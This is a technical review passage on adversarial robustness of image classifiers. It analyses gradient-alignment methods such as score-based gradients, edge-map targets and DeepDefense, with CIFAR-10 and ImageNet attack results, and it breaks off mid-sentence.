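The left side is the input gradient of an ideal classifier's log probability for class y. The right side is the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score, and a diffusion model can supply both. Ganz and colleagues used this difference as a target and called it a *score-based gradient* (SBG). They trained one diffusion model per dataset, with an extra "no particular class" label for images drawn evenly from all classes.

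The formula applies to noisy images, but the classifier receives clean ones, so the method assumes that log p(y | x) is close to log p(y | x_t) at a suitable noise level. With very little noise, the two scores are almost identical and their difference is not meaningful. With too much noise, the difference has little to do with the image. A medium level gave targets that were both recognisable and specific to the image. For example, the "dog" target for a picture of a frog turned the frog's head into a dog's.

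A standard formula for denoising, known as Tweedie's formula, shows why the noise level matters. If x_t is the clean image x₀ multiplied by a plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t)=\frac{a}{\sigma^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,y]-\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\Big)$$

The target is thus the difference between two guesses at the clean image, one made with the class label and one without. Both guesses are the original image when there is almost no noise. When there is only noise, they are the average image of the class and the average of all images, so every image gets the same target for a given class.

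The assumption about noise levels is too weak for the method, because two functions can have nearly equal values at a point but very different gradients there. p(y | x_t) also describes the best possible classifier of *noisy* images, which has to ignore changes that look like noise, so its gradients may already reflect some robustness.

### A test in two dimensions

Ganz and colleagues first tried nearest-neighbour targets on points in a plane. All 6,000 training points lay on the line x₂ = 2x₁, in six clusters that alternated between two classes. Neighbouring clusters were about 45 units apart, so an attacker limited to an L2 distance of 15 could not move a typical point halfway to the other class. After ordinary training, a small network classified every test point correctly, but ten-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. Training with the gradient targets kept accuracy on clean points at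 100% and raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%.

The ordinary network's decision boundary ran close to the line, where there were no data to keep it away. The targets point along the line, so training on them penalises any part of the gradient that points off it, and this moves the boundary away from the data. The experiment is a trained version of the earlier example in which x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify the same points equally well. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge that "perceptually aligned" here means only that the gradient follows the data.

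Yohann Zerbib repeated this test in a blog post about the work of Ganz and colleagues. His network classified 583 of 600 attacked points correctly when trained with the targets and 35 when trained without them.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The test began with a check that the gradients had become perceptually aligned. Targeted PGD with a large epsilon produced features of the target class in networks trained with every kind of gradient target, but not in ordinarily trained networks. The table shows percentage accuracy for a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, with AutoAttack at L2 0.5 and L-infinity 8/255.

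| Training | ResNet-18: clean | L2 | L-infinity | Transformer: clean | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 80.51 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| One image | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 | 78.06 | 15.47 | 0.21 |
| Class mean | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 | 78.98 | 13.73 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 | 79.00 | 13.91 | 0.15 |
| Score-based gradients | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 | 85.75 | 61.02 | 22.10 |
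| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 | 62.20 | 42.80 | 24.62 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 | 72.81 | 42.99 | 8.13 |

Gradient masking does not explain these results. Ganz and colleagues had earlier reported accuracy under 20-step PGD for the simple targets, on networks with exactly the same clean accuracies. AutoAttack lowered those figures by only three to four and a half points, whereas it removed nearly all the apparent robustness of JARN, the earlier method that trained gradients to look like images. Over three runs with one-image targets, the standard deviation was below one point on every measure, so the gap of eight points or more between score-based gradients and the simple targets on ResNet-18 is real. The difference between one-image and class-mean targets under L2 attacks could be chance.

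All the targets protected better against L2 attacks than against L-infinity attacks. Ganz and colleagues suspect this is because cosine similarity is a Euclidean measure. A more specific explanation, based on the linearised distance, is that spread-out gradients protect less against L-infinity attacks. One-image targets are differences between two whole pictures, so they include the background, whereas score-based gradients mostly change the object. This may be why the advantage of score-based gradients over one-image targets is proportionally much larger under L-infinity attacks.

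The gap between targets was far larger on the transformer, where the simple targets gave at most 15% accuracy under L2 attacks and score-based gradients gave 61%. However, Ganz and colleagues used the best λ they found for each target, which was 0.1 for the simple targets and 3 for score-based gradients (on ResNet-18, 0.2 and 1.5). They conclude that better targets deserve more weight, which is plausible, since a network can follow a good target closely without losing accuracy. But giving the loss term thirty times the weight also strengthens any effect it has regardless of the target's content, and this could explain part of the gap.

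In their conference talk, Ganz and colleagues instead reported that the transformer trained with score-based gradients reached 81.28% clean accuracy and 57.80% under L2 attacks. By these figures, it still far outperforms their adversarially trained transformers, but its clean accuracy is less than one point higher than with ordinary training, rather than five.

### Other datasets and attacks

The next table shows ResNet-18 results on three more datasets. STL has only 5,000 training images at a higher resolution than CIFAR-10's. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 images in 200 classes. The L2 bound was again 0.5, and the L-infinity bound was 4/255 on STL and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. Ganz and colleagues give no bounds for Tiny ImageNet and no adversarially trained network to compare with.

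| Dataset | Training | Clean | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | ordinary | 82.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| STL | class mean | 70.66 | 58.90 | 33.71 |
| STL | score-based gradients | 74.79 | 65.96 | 43.53 |
| STL | adversarial, L-infinity | 54.90 | 46.33 | 28.30 |
| STL | adversarial, L2 | 54.99 | 46.04 | 23.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 74.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | class mean | 58.89 | 19.94 | 2.78 |
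| CIFAR-100 | score-based gradients | 55.94 | 29.25 | 8.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial, L-infinity | 52.92 | 26.31 | 14.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial, L2 | 58.05 | 30.51 | 8.03 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ordinary | 61.19 | 2.37 | 0.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | class mean | 50.04 | 19.21 | 3.14 |
| Tiny ImageNet | score-based gradients | 57.40 | 25.21 | 5.50 |

The L2 figures on STL are high partly because the test is easier. An STL image has nine times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a perturbation of the same L2 length changes each value by a third as much on average. The workshop version used a bound of 1.5 on STL, which exactly compensates for this, and class-mean targets then gave 40.7% under PGD.

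Score-based gradients also worked on other kinds of network. Three sizes of VGG (an older convolutional design) and an MLP-Mixer (which uses neither convolution nor attention) had between 36% and 42% accuracy under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

The CIFAR-10 network trained with score-based gradients withstood larger L2 perturbations better than the adversarially trained networks did. At an L2 bound of 1, its accuracy was 30.4%, compared with 25.3% and 18.8% for the networks trained against L-infinity and L2 attacks. At an L-infinity bound of 16/255, the accuracies were 1.9%, 8.0% and 0.5%, in the same order. Adversarial training with a larger epsilon would do better at these distances, as Ganz and colleagues point out, but it would reduce clean accuracy further.

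They also compared it with the L2 adversarially trained network on seven other attacks. It did better on five, including blurring (51.5% versus 28.0%), reduced contrast (44.7% versus 20.0%) and a mixed L1 and L2 attack called EAD (33.6% versus 8.6%). It was slightly worse on blended random noise and on an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. This is some evidence that the gradient term does more than reproduce the effect of training against one threat model.

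A training step took less than half as long as one with seven-step adversarial training. This comparison excludes the several hours spent training the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, though one diffusion model can supply targets for many classifiers.

### What a fixed picture can teach a network

Using one arbitrary image per class as the gradient target gave ResNet-18 46.63% accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 55.39% for score-based gradients. Under L-infinity attacks, its accuracy was a little over half that of score-based gradients. Even students of robust teachers were not far more accurate than models trained with one-image targets. Under 20-step L2 PGD, Ganz and colleagues measured 49.7% accuracy with one-image targets, and 58.5% and 65.0% for students of two robust teachers.

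It is possible to work out what a network would be like if it matched such targets perfectly. Suppose that from every possible image, each logit's gradient points straight at the class picture:

$$\nabla z_j(x)=c_j(x)\,(r_j-x),\qquad c_j(x)>0$$

A small step at right angles to r_j − x then leaves z_j unchanged. Steps of this kind trace out a sphere around r_j, so the logit has the same value everywhere on the sphere. It follows that

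$$z_j(x)=h_j\big(\|x-r_j\|\big)$$

for some decreasing function h_j. Each score depends only on the distance between the image and a fixed prototype.

Such a score is hard to attack. A perturbation of length ε changes any distance by at most ε, and two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures are typically about 20 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 0.5 changes a distance of that size by at most 2.5%, so the logit barely moves unless h_j happens to be very steep. If c is the same constant for all classes, the difference between two logits is even simpler:

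$$z_i(x)-z_j(x)=c\,(r_i-r_j)\cdot x+\text{constant}$$

The decision boundaries are then flat, so they have no curvature that could make adversarial examples harder for an attack to find. The length of the gradient is at most c times the length of the difference between two images.

The derivation does not require r_j to show a member of class j, so ten different images of random noise would make the scores just as smooth. One-image targets also make the generative test of alignment easy to pass, because following a gradient that points toward a picture of a horse makes that picture appear. Ganz and colleagues were surprised that networks trained only at the data points gave meaningful changes far from those points. For the simple targets, a network that has learned something close to a distance function would do this.

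A network cannot match the targets perfectly and also classify well, because comparing raw pixels with ten fixed pictures is a poor way to recognise objects. The 79% clean accuracy shows that the trained network learned much more than this comparison. But the gradient term still pulls every logit toward a smooth function, which may account for much of the robustness.

If smoothness is what matters, targets that change abruptly from one image to the next should work less well. The nearest-neighbour target changes abruptly whenever a different picture becomes the closest one. On CIFAR-10 it gave the least robustness of the simple targets, although Ganz and colleagues had expected it to be a better compromise than the other two. But on STL it gave the most, with 41.9% accuracy under L2 PGD at a bound of 1.5, against 36.7% for the one-image target. The comparison between simple targets therefore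 does not settle whether smoothness matters.

### What the targets of different classes have in common

Every target of the form r_j − x includes the term −x, whatever the class. A network could match this shared term by adding the same function to all its logits, which, as shown earlier, changes no decision. How much could this alone reduce the loss?

If images scatter independently around an overall mean, the one-image targets for two different classes have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Class-mean targets are more alike, because averages of many images differ less than single images do. If a class mean's average squared distance from the overall mean is a tenth of a single image's, the similarity between two class-mean targets is about 0.91. Increasing the contrast of the class means, as Ganz and colleagues allow, would lower this figure.

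Now let r̄ be the average of the ten class pictures, and add the function

$$q(x)=-\frac{c}{2}\|x-\bar r\|^2,\qquad \nabla q(x)=c\,(\bar r-x)$$

to every logit. Under the same assumptions, the gradient of q has a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with each one-image target and 0.96 with each class-mean target. If c is large enough, an undefended network could thus remove roughly three-quarters of the gradient loss in the first case and nearly all of it in the second, while remaining just as easy to fool.

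The trained networks became robust, so they did not rely on this shortcut alone. One possible reason is that the common part would have to be large enough to outweigh the noisy part of each logit gradient. Training can reach the same cosine by shrinking the noisy part instead, which helps against attacks.

Score-based gradients leave less room for the shortcut. A diffusion model's best guess without a label is the average of its guesses for each label, weighted by how probable each class is. With exact scores, the targets therefore satisfy

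$$\sum_j p(j\mid x_t)\,g(x,j)=0$$

Any direction that has a positive cosine with one class's score-based target has a negative cosine with another's. The logits must therefore have different gradients to match these targets, which matters because only differences between logits affect decisions. Part of the advantage of score-based gradients could come from this property, which is unrelated to how they look. Ganz and colleagues did not report how similar the targets were across classes.

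The advantage may also come from robustness inherited from the diffusion model. That model never trained on adversarial examples, so it meets the conditions that Ganz and colleagues set. But its scores imply a classifier that tolerates Gaussian noise, which is also the basis of randomized smoothing. Ganz and colleagues argue against robust teachers because labels and gradients together copy a classifier to first order. The same objection would apply here if the implied classifier is robust.

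### Gradient length and meaningless targets

Ganz and colleagues respond to the suspicion that small gradients explain their results by saying that their loss ignores gradient length. They present the loss as an alternative to gradient-norm penalties and say that work on those penalties neither promotes nor exhibits perceptually aligned gradients. Later evidence contradicts the last point, since the norm-penalised ImageNet network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had gradients that followed image edges. The slides for Ganz and colleagues' own talk also list norm penalties among the robust training methods that produce aligned gradients.

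A loss that does not depend on gradient length can still shorten the gradient. By the earlier identity, for a given change in a logit between two images, a larger cosine with the line joining them means a shorter gradient. If the cosine rises from 0.02 to 0.5, the gradient must become about 25 times shorter. Ganz and colleagues did not report gradient norms for any network, so their results do not show how much the gradients shortened.

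A pure norm penalty can produce more robustness than score-based gradients where the two can be compared. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gave 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 24.0% for score-based gradients, with nearly the same clean accuracy. The training recipes differed, and the norm penalty has a form that suits L-infinity attacks, so this doesn't show that the penalty would also do better under L2 attacks. But it shows that this level of L-infinity robustness doesn't require a perceptual target.

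Ganz and colleagues did not try meaningless targets either. In the closest published control, Noack and colleagues permuted the pixels of targets from a robust teacher. A more direct control would keep the form r_j − x but replace each class picture with static of the same brightness and contrast. If L2 robust accuracy stayed near 47%, the prototype explanation would be largely right. If it fell sharply, the content of the pictures would matter. Swapping the class pictures, so that the "truck" target points at a frog, would be a less clean control because those targets would also conflict with the labels.

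Changing the loss weight is not a substitute. With score-based gradients, a larger λ made the large-epsilon pictures look more like their target classes and also raised robust accuracy, which Ganz and colleagues take as evidence of a correlation between the two. But λ also strengthens any smoothing or shortening of the gradient. The workshop study by Ganz and colleagues gives numbers for class-mean targets on CIFAR-10, with 20-step PGD as the attack:

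| λ | Clean | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.39 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 88.40 | 36.43 | 4.88 |
| 0.4 | 81.41 | 50.62 | 15.65 |
| 1 | 72.63 | 48.73 | 19.47 |

Raising λ to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy by five points and increased L2 robustness by 36 points. Between λ = 0.4 and λ = 1, clean accuracy fell by another nine points and L2 robustness also fell slightly. Too much weight on the crude targets apparently interferes with recognising the object.

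### Clean accuracy and the adversarial baselines

Training ResNet-18 with score-based gradients lowered its clean CIFAR-10 accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as adversarial training against L2 attacks did. Under L2 attack, each network still correctly classified about 70% of the images it had classified correctly when clean, so the difference in their L2 robust accuracy comes entirely from the difference in their clean accuracy.

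Ganz and colleagues call their method comparable to adversarial training, but the adversarially trained networks they used as baselines were weak. Their baseline had 37.6% accuracy at L-infinity 8/255, while RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, lists adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with 51% to 52% without extra data. Even fast one-step methods on a close variant of the same network reach 43% to 44%. For L2 attacks at 0.5, their baseline had 60.8%, while RobustBench's page on PyPI, a Python package repository, lists 67.7% for a network of the same size.

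Training for too long may explain part of the shortfall. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarial training overfits badly, which greatly reduces robust accuracy on new images. The 67.7% network comes from that paper. Ganz and colleagues trained their baselines for 100 epochs with the same settings as their own method. Overfitting is probably worst on STL, which has 5,000 training images. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy on STL from 83% to 55%. The claim that gradient targets beat adversarial training when data are scarce therefore needs a comparison with better-tuned adversarial training.

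A diffusion model can also help adversarial training by generating extra training images. Networks of ResNet-18 size trained this way reach 74% to 76% at L2 0.5, according to the list on PyPI. As a defence, score-based gradients are therefore about 20 points behind adversarial training that also uses a diffusion model. This gap doesn't weaken the evidence that the gradient term produces robustness, because an ordinarily trained network has none under the same attacks.

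### Adding the gradient term to adversarial training

If aligned gradients help by themselves, making an adversarially trained network's gradients more aligned might make it more robust. Ganz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training on a ResNet-18 and with TRADES on the larger Wide ResNet-34-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. The table again gives AutoAttack accuracy at L2 0.5 and L-infinity 8/255.

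| Training | Clean | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, L2, with gradient term | 85.54 | 61.73 | 23.52 |
| TRADES, L-infinity | 83.04 | 57.41 | 43.54 |
| TRADES, L-infinity, with gradient term | 84.59 | 62.66 | 45.78 |

The improvements in the two cases were 0.9 and 2.2 points against the attack used in training, and 3.9 and 5.3 points against the other kind of attack. The larger gains against the other kind fit the broader protection that score-based gradients gave by themselves.

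These gains also depend on weak baselines. Adding the gradient term raised accuracy to 45.8%, but RobustBench lists the published TRADES network, which has the same architecture, at 53.1% for almost the same L-infinity bound. Any regularisation that reduces overfitting might produce a gain of this size, so starting from a well-trained network would make the experiment more informative.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the internal representations of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with those of robust classifiers from RobustBench. The more robust classifiers tended to resemble the diffusion model more closely, but they also had better clean accuracy, which might explain the resemblance. Because of this resemblance, the paper uses diffusion representations as an extra training signal for robust classifiers, in place of the scores that Ganz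 and colleagues used.

### Independent evidence

No other group appears to have published a rerun of the CIFAR-10 experiments. Anyone who attempts one will have to search for the loss weights again, because the two versions of the paper give different values. For the simple targets, λ is 0.4 or 0.5 in the workshop version and 0.2 in the conference version, although both report the same clean accuracies to two decimal places.

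The closest independent test is by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who also constrained only the gradient's direction. Their edge-aligned ImageNet network kept 35% accuracy under attack, which they consider significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result confirms that supervising direction can work on a much harder dataset, with another architecture and without a diffusion model.

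*DiffAug* (2023) offers weaker support. It reports that adding noise to images and removing it with a diffusion model before classification makes classifiers more robust and gives them perceptually aligned gradients. Both properties follow from the same processing step, so that step could equally well have caused each of them separately, without the aligned gradients causing the robustness.

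## Aligning gradients with the input image itself

Some methods compute the target gradient from the input image alone, without the information about each class's appearance that class pictures and diffusion scores carry. These methods are meant to reproduce directly what people first noticed about robust networks, that their gradients resemble the input image. On ImageNet, training with an edge map of the image as the target gave substantial robustness, but two variants that used the same edge map gave none.

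### Edge maps as targets

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues build the target from two derivative filters, g_u and g_v, which measure how fast the image changes horizontally and vertically around each pixel:

$$E(x)=|g_u*x|^2+|g_v*x|^2$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, which applies a filter at every position in the image. E(x) is nonnegative because of the squares, and it is large along outlines and close to zero in flat areas.

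Training adds a cosine loss between this map and the gradient of a single logit:

$$L_{\text{edge}}(x)=L_{\cos}\big(\nabla_x z_t(x),\,E(x)\big),\qquad t\sim\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{0.5}\right)$$

Training samples the class t with probability proportional to the square of its predicted probability. If "frog" has a predicted probability of 0.6 and "toad" 0.3, training supervises the frog logit four times as often as the toad logit. Unlikely classes receive almost no supervision. No term in the loss constrains the length of the gradient.

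The table compares the result with the other Swin-B networks from the same study. AutoAttack used an L-infinity bound of 4/255. The last two columns give the correlation across pixels between the log of the gradient's size and the log of the edge map, averaged over 10,000 validation images.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Edges and saliency map | Edges and loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
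| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge regularization | 76.80 | 35.02 | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Norm penalty | 77.78 | 51.58 | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 56.16 | +0.56 | +0.57 |

Edge regularization gave 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at nearly the same clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues contrast this with the small gains Ganz and colleagues got on Tiny ImageNet. But the two studies used very different networks, and only Swin-B was pretrained, so the contrast is weak evidence about which targets are better.

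### The same edge map with other gradients

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the loss gradient with the edge map before settling on the logit gradient. After 27 epochs, the cosine similarity was still 0.00, the gradients looked like those of an ordinary network, and the network was not robust. Because the loss gradient never aligned with the edge map, this experiment does not show what such alignment would achieve.

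The target may explain why training stalled. If the loss gradient points along the edge map, brightening the pixels on an image's outlines makes the network less sure of the right answer. The network would have to respond this way to every image of every class, which probably conflicts with using outlines to recognise objects. Aligning logit gradients is easier, because the logits of all classes can rise together.

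The other variant aligned the saliency map, which contains only the gradient's absolute values, with the image. This time training converged, and the saliency map resembled the image. But the gradient's sign flipped between nearby pixels, and the network was again not robust.

A small example shows why the sign of the gradient matters. Suppose that at four neighbouring pixels on an outline, one network has the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has (1, −1, 1, −1). Their saliency maps are identical there, and an attacker who can change each pixel by ε can shift either network's score by 4ε. But if all four pixels brighten by 0.5, the first score rises by 2 and the second stays the same. Real objects differ mostly in patches and strokes wider than a pixel, so a network whose gradient alternates in sign needs a much larger gradient to tell classes apart. An attacker can then shift its score further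 with the same ε.

A network's gradients can therefore be largest exactly where a person would look while the network remains vulnerable to adversarial attacks. So highlighting the relevant parts of an image, one common meaning of perceptual alignment, is not sufficient for robustness. The evidence for this variant is qualitative, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show its gradients on a ResNet-50 but give no accuracy figure.

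JARN, an earlier method that trained loss gradients to fool a discriminator into classifying them as real images, fits the same pattern. Chan and colleagues noticed that its gradients covered a larger part of each picture than those of an adversarially trained network, which were concentrated in small regions around the object. They suggest this is because fooling the discriminator requires reproducing the picture's details. The gradients of robust networks thus don't quite resemble the whole image, and JARN had almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

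### A target without a class

The success of the logit version is puzzling because the edge map is the same for every class. A network could match the edge map at every training image by adding the same function to every logit, and Srinivas and Fleuret showed that doing so changes no decision.

This shortcut is harder to learn here than with class pictures. A target of the form r_j − x is exactly the gradient of a simple function, a negative squared distance. The edge map has no such function behind it, as a toy case shows. Take a ring of three pixels, and let each pixel's edge value be the squared difference between the other two:

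$$E=\big((x_2-x_3)^2,\;(x_3-x_1)^2,\;(x_1-x_2)^2\big)$$

A field E can be parallel to a function's gradient throughout a region only if E · (∇ × E) is zero there. Here the product is 6(x₂ − x₃)(x₃ − x₁)(x₁ − x₂), which is zero only where two pixels are equal. A shared function can still fit any finite set of images, but no simple rule makes it fit new ones.

The loss gradient can be used to check directly whether the network relied on the shortcut, because adding the same function to every logit leaves this gradient unchanged. Its correlation with edges rose from −0.44 to +0.39. The differences between logits, which determine the network's decisions, therefore changed too, even though training never supervised them directly.

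The same column helps explain why the edge-trained network's robust accuracy is 21 points lower than the adversarially trained network's, even though its saliency map is more aligned (0.61 against 0.56). The accuracy gap is too large to be sampling error across 10,000 images. Part of the explanation is that edge regularization trains for nearly the same quantity that the correlation measures. But the saliency map and the loss gradient also give correlations that differ by 0.22 in the edge-trained network, while the two are almost equal in the norm-penalised and adversarially trained networks. A difference like this would arise if some of the alignment came from a component that all logits share and that does nothing for robustness.

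Ranking the networks by the alignment of their loss gradients instead puts the edge-trained network between the ordinary network and the other two, which matches its place in robust accuracy. This suggests that the loss gradient is the more relevant measure of alignment. However, the comparison covers only four networks, and the measure barely separates the networks trained with the norm penalty and with adversarial training, whose robust accuracies differ by 4.6 points.

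### Whether perceptual similarity was the cause

The edge result counts against the view that alignment is only a by-product of robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues go further and call it significant evidence that perceptual similarity "directly causes robustness", but the words "perceptual" and "directly" are harder to justify.

The edge map is a weak stand-in for perception. Following an edge-map gradient from a picture of a frog would brighten the frog's outlines, whatever the target class. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not report what images the trained network's gradients generate, so it is unclear whether they are perceptually aligned in the generative sense. Their result concerns a cruder property, sensitivity concentrated on edges with a consistent sign.

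The case for a direct effect is that the loss constrains only the gradient's direction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say the edge result does not depend on gradient norm. However, their measurements of gradient length, curvature and local linearity leave out the edge-trained network, so they do not show that its gradients stayed long. It would be surprising if they had. In a publicly available adversarially trained Swin-B, the mean L1 norm of the loss gradient was 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 where it succeeded, compared with about 3,900 in an ordinary Swin-B. A network that withstands AutoAttack on a third of all images very probably has much shorter gradients than the ordinary Swin-B.

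Shorter gradients would not refute the causal claim, because turning a gradient toward the differences between classes is one way to shorten it. But they would not show whether the edges mattered. The failed saliency variant suggests that much of the robustness comes from the target's smoothness and consistent sign, which other targets also have. One could test this by training with the edge map of another picture chosen at random, or with a uniform grey image. If either gave robust accuracy near 35%, resemblance to the input would explain little of the robustness.

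The paper's practical proposal depends less on this question. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that an architecture built to rely on edges might be robust even after ordinary training, and that such an architecture is easier to imagine than one designed to have small gradients.

### The argument behind DeepDefense

*DeepDefense*, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses the image itself as the target, without an edge filter. It also applies the idea inside the network. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is the input to layer l, so that h⁽¹⁾ is the image x, training minimises

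$$L_{\text{task}}+\sum_{l}\beta_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h^{(l)},\nabla_{h^{(l)}}L\rangle}{\|h^{(l)}\|\,\|\nabla_{h^{(l)}}L\|}\right)$$

where β_l sets the strength at each layer. The layer-wise terms are meant to stop a perturbation from growing as it passes through the network.

Lin and colleagues split any perturbation into a radial part, which runs along the image, and a tangential part at right angles to it. If the alignment is perfect, the loss gradient is λx for some number λ. For a tangential perturbation δ, the first-order change in the loss is then

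$$\nabla L\cdot\delta=\lambda\,x\cdot\delta=0$$

An attacker must therefore work in the radial direction, where, they argue, activation functions and normalization layers suppress the perturbation anyway.

The equation is correct but proves less than it seems to. To first order, the loss changes only along the gradient, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 harmless dimensions out of 3,072 whether or not the gradient looks like the image. An attacker can still perturb the image along the gradient, and the damage then depends on the gradient's length.

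The defence therefore depends on the claim that radial perturbations do little harm, but this claim conflicts with the alignment. If changing the image's scale had no effect on the loss, the derivative along x would be zero. With a gradient of λx, that derivative is λ‖x‖², which is zero only if the whole gradient is zero. The network in the CIFAR-10 experiments also has no normalization layers, only two convolutional layers with pooling and three fully connected layers.

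The argument would be sounder with evidence that the decision boundary is far away along the radial direction, but it would still not account for curvature.

The radial direction also depends on how pixel values are scaled, which is an arbitrary choice. Lin and colleagues scaled them from −1 to 1, so zero is mid-grey and moving away from it in the image's direction increases contrast. With values from 0 to 1, the same term would favour changes in brightness.

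### DeepDefense under attack

Lin and colleagues trained each type of network five times and attacked only test images that all of them classified correctly, so the percentages below overstate accuracy on the full test set. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD. One column shows Lin and colleagues' own implementation of edge regularization, so the experiment is also a partial replication on CIFAR-10.

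| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial | Edge target | Image target, first layer | Image target, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| PGD | 8.3 | 24.6 | 62.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| APGD | 0.1 | 42.5 | 33.8 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| Square Attack | 8.1 | 27.9 | 45.1 | 54.3 | 57.3 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.0 | 28.0 | 15.4 | 21.5 | 19.4 |

Lin and colleagues emphasise the attacks under which their method leads adversarial training, by 25 points for FGSM and 15 for APGD. Under targeted APGD, it is behind by nine. That attack, which Croce and Hein designed, does not follow the usual loss. For each of the nine likeliest wrong classes t, it maximises

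$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The ratio stays the same if one adds a constant to all logits or multiplies them by a positive number. It therefore tests each rival class directly, whereas the alignment term supervises only one mixture of the output gradients. Because AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack fails, the three-layer network could score at most 19% under a working version of it.

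The results for Square Attack, which uses no gradients, are another sign of gradient masking. It was about as effective as PGD against the ordinary network (8.1% and 8.3%) and slightly less effective against the adversarially trained one, but much more effective against all three networks trained with gradient targets. Lin and colleagues give no ε for these results, and it may differ between attacks, since the adversarially trained network did better under APGD than under plain PGD, which is normally the weaker attack. The change in ranking between attacks is therefore more informative than any single figure.

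The remaining gains may still be real. Under targeted APGD, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero, while the networks with gradient targets kept 15% to 22%. The network with the edge target reached 55% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy, close to the 62% on ImageNet. The adversarially trained network had an average cosine of only 0.001 between its loss gradient and the test images. Robustness evidently does not require the loss gradient to point along the image, although the average could also be near zero because positive and negative cosines cancel out.

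Lin and colleagues also report that DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, needed far larger changes to mislead their networks. They explain that the alignment steers DeepFool along the radial direction, where networks are hardest to fool. This steering is gradient masking if shorter adversarial perturbations exist in other directions, which is possible because the distance DeepFool finds is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

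Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing on black backgrounds, suggest how alignment can weaken an attack without removing adversarial examples. With identical settings, FGSM produced a mean squared change to the images of 0.108 for the ordinary network and 0.057 for the aligned ones. This is probably because a gradient aligned with the image makes the attack darken dark pixels, and black pixels cannot get darker. Clipping to the allowed pixel range then removes much of the perturbation, while an attack that follows a different loss can brighten the background instead.

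Two of the Fashion-MNIST networks had almost the same alignment but differed widely in robustness. On test images, the cosine between the loss gradient and the input was 0.84 when training aligned only the first layer and 0.85 when it aligned deeper layers as well. Under targeted APGD, the first network kept 43.5% accuracy, compared with 38.2% for adversarial training, and the second kept 17.0%. Lin and colleagues suggest that random variation or overfitting may explain why deeper alignment did worse here, but the gap is more than ten times the standard deviation of either result. Since both networks' gradients matched new images about equally well, alignment at the input cannot explain the gap.

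## Classifiers built from generative models

Gradient supervision moves a classifier's gradients closer to a generative model's scores, but only at the training images. Another option is to classify with the generative model itself. If the model is exact, the classifier's gradient at every input is a difference between scores. If perceptually aligned gradients were enough for robustness, such classifiers should be very robust. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy under L2 attacks has ranged from 0% to 77%.

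### Classifying by Bayes' rule

A *generative classifier* estimates how probable an image is within each class and chooses the class that makes it most probable. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)}$$

The input gradient of log p(y | x) is then the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. Ganz and colleagues estimated this difference from noisy images and trained their classifiers' gradients to match its direction, whereas the gradient of an exact generative classifier has both its direction and its length.

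Diffusion models do not output p(x | y), however. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, replaced its logarithm with a lower bound that a diffusion model can compute:

$$z_y(x)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon,t}\big[w_t\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\varepsilon\|_2^2\big]$$

Here x_t is the image after adding noise ε at level t, ε_θ is the network's prediction of that noise given the label y, and w_t weights the noise levels. The classifier adds noise to the image, predicts the noise once for each label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error.

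An attacker follows the gradient of this expression, which is

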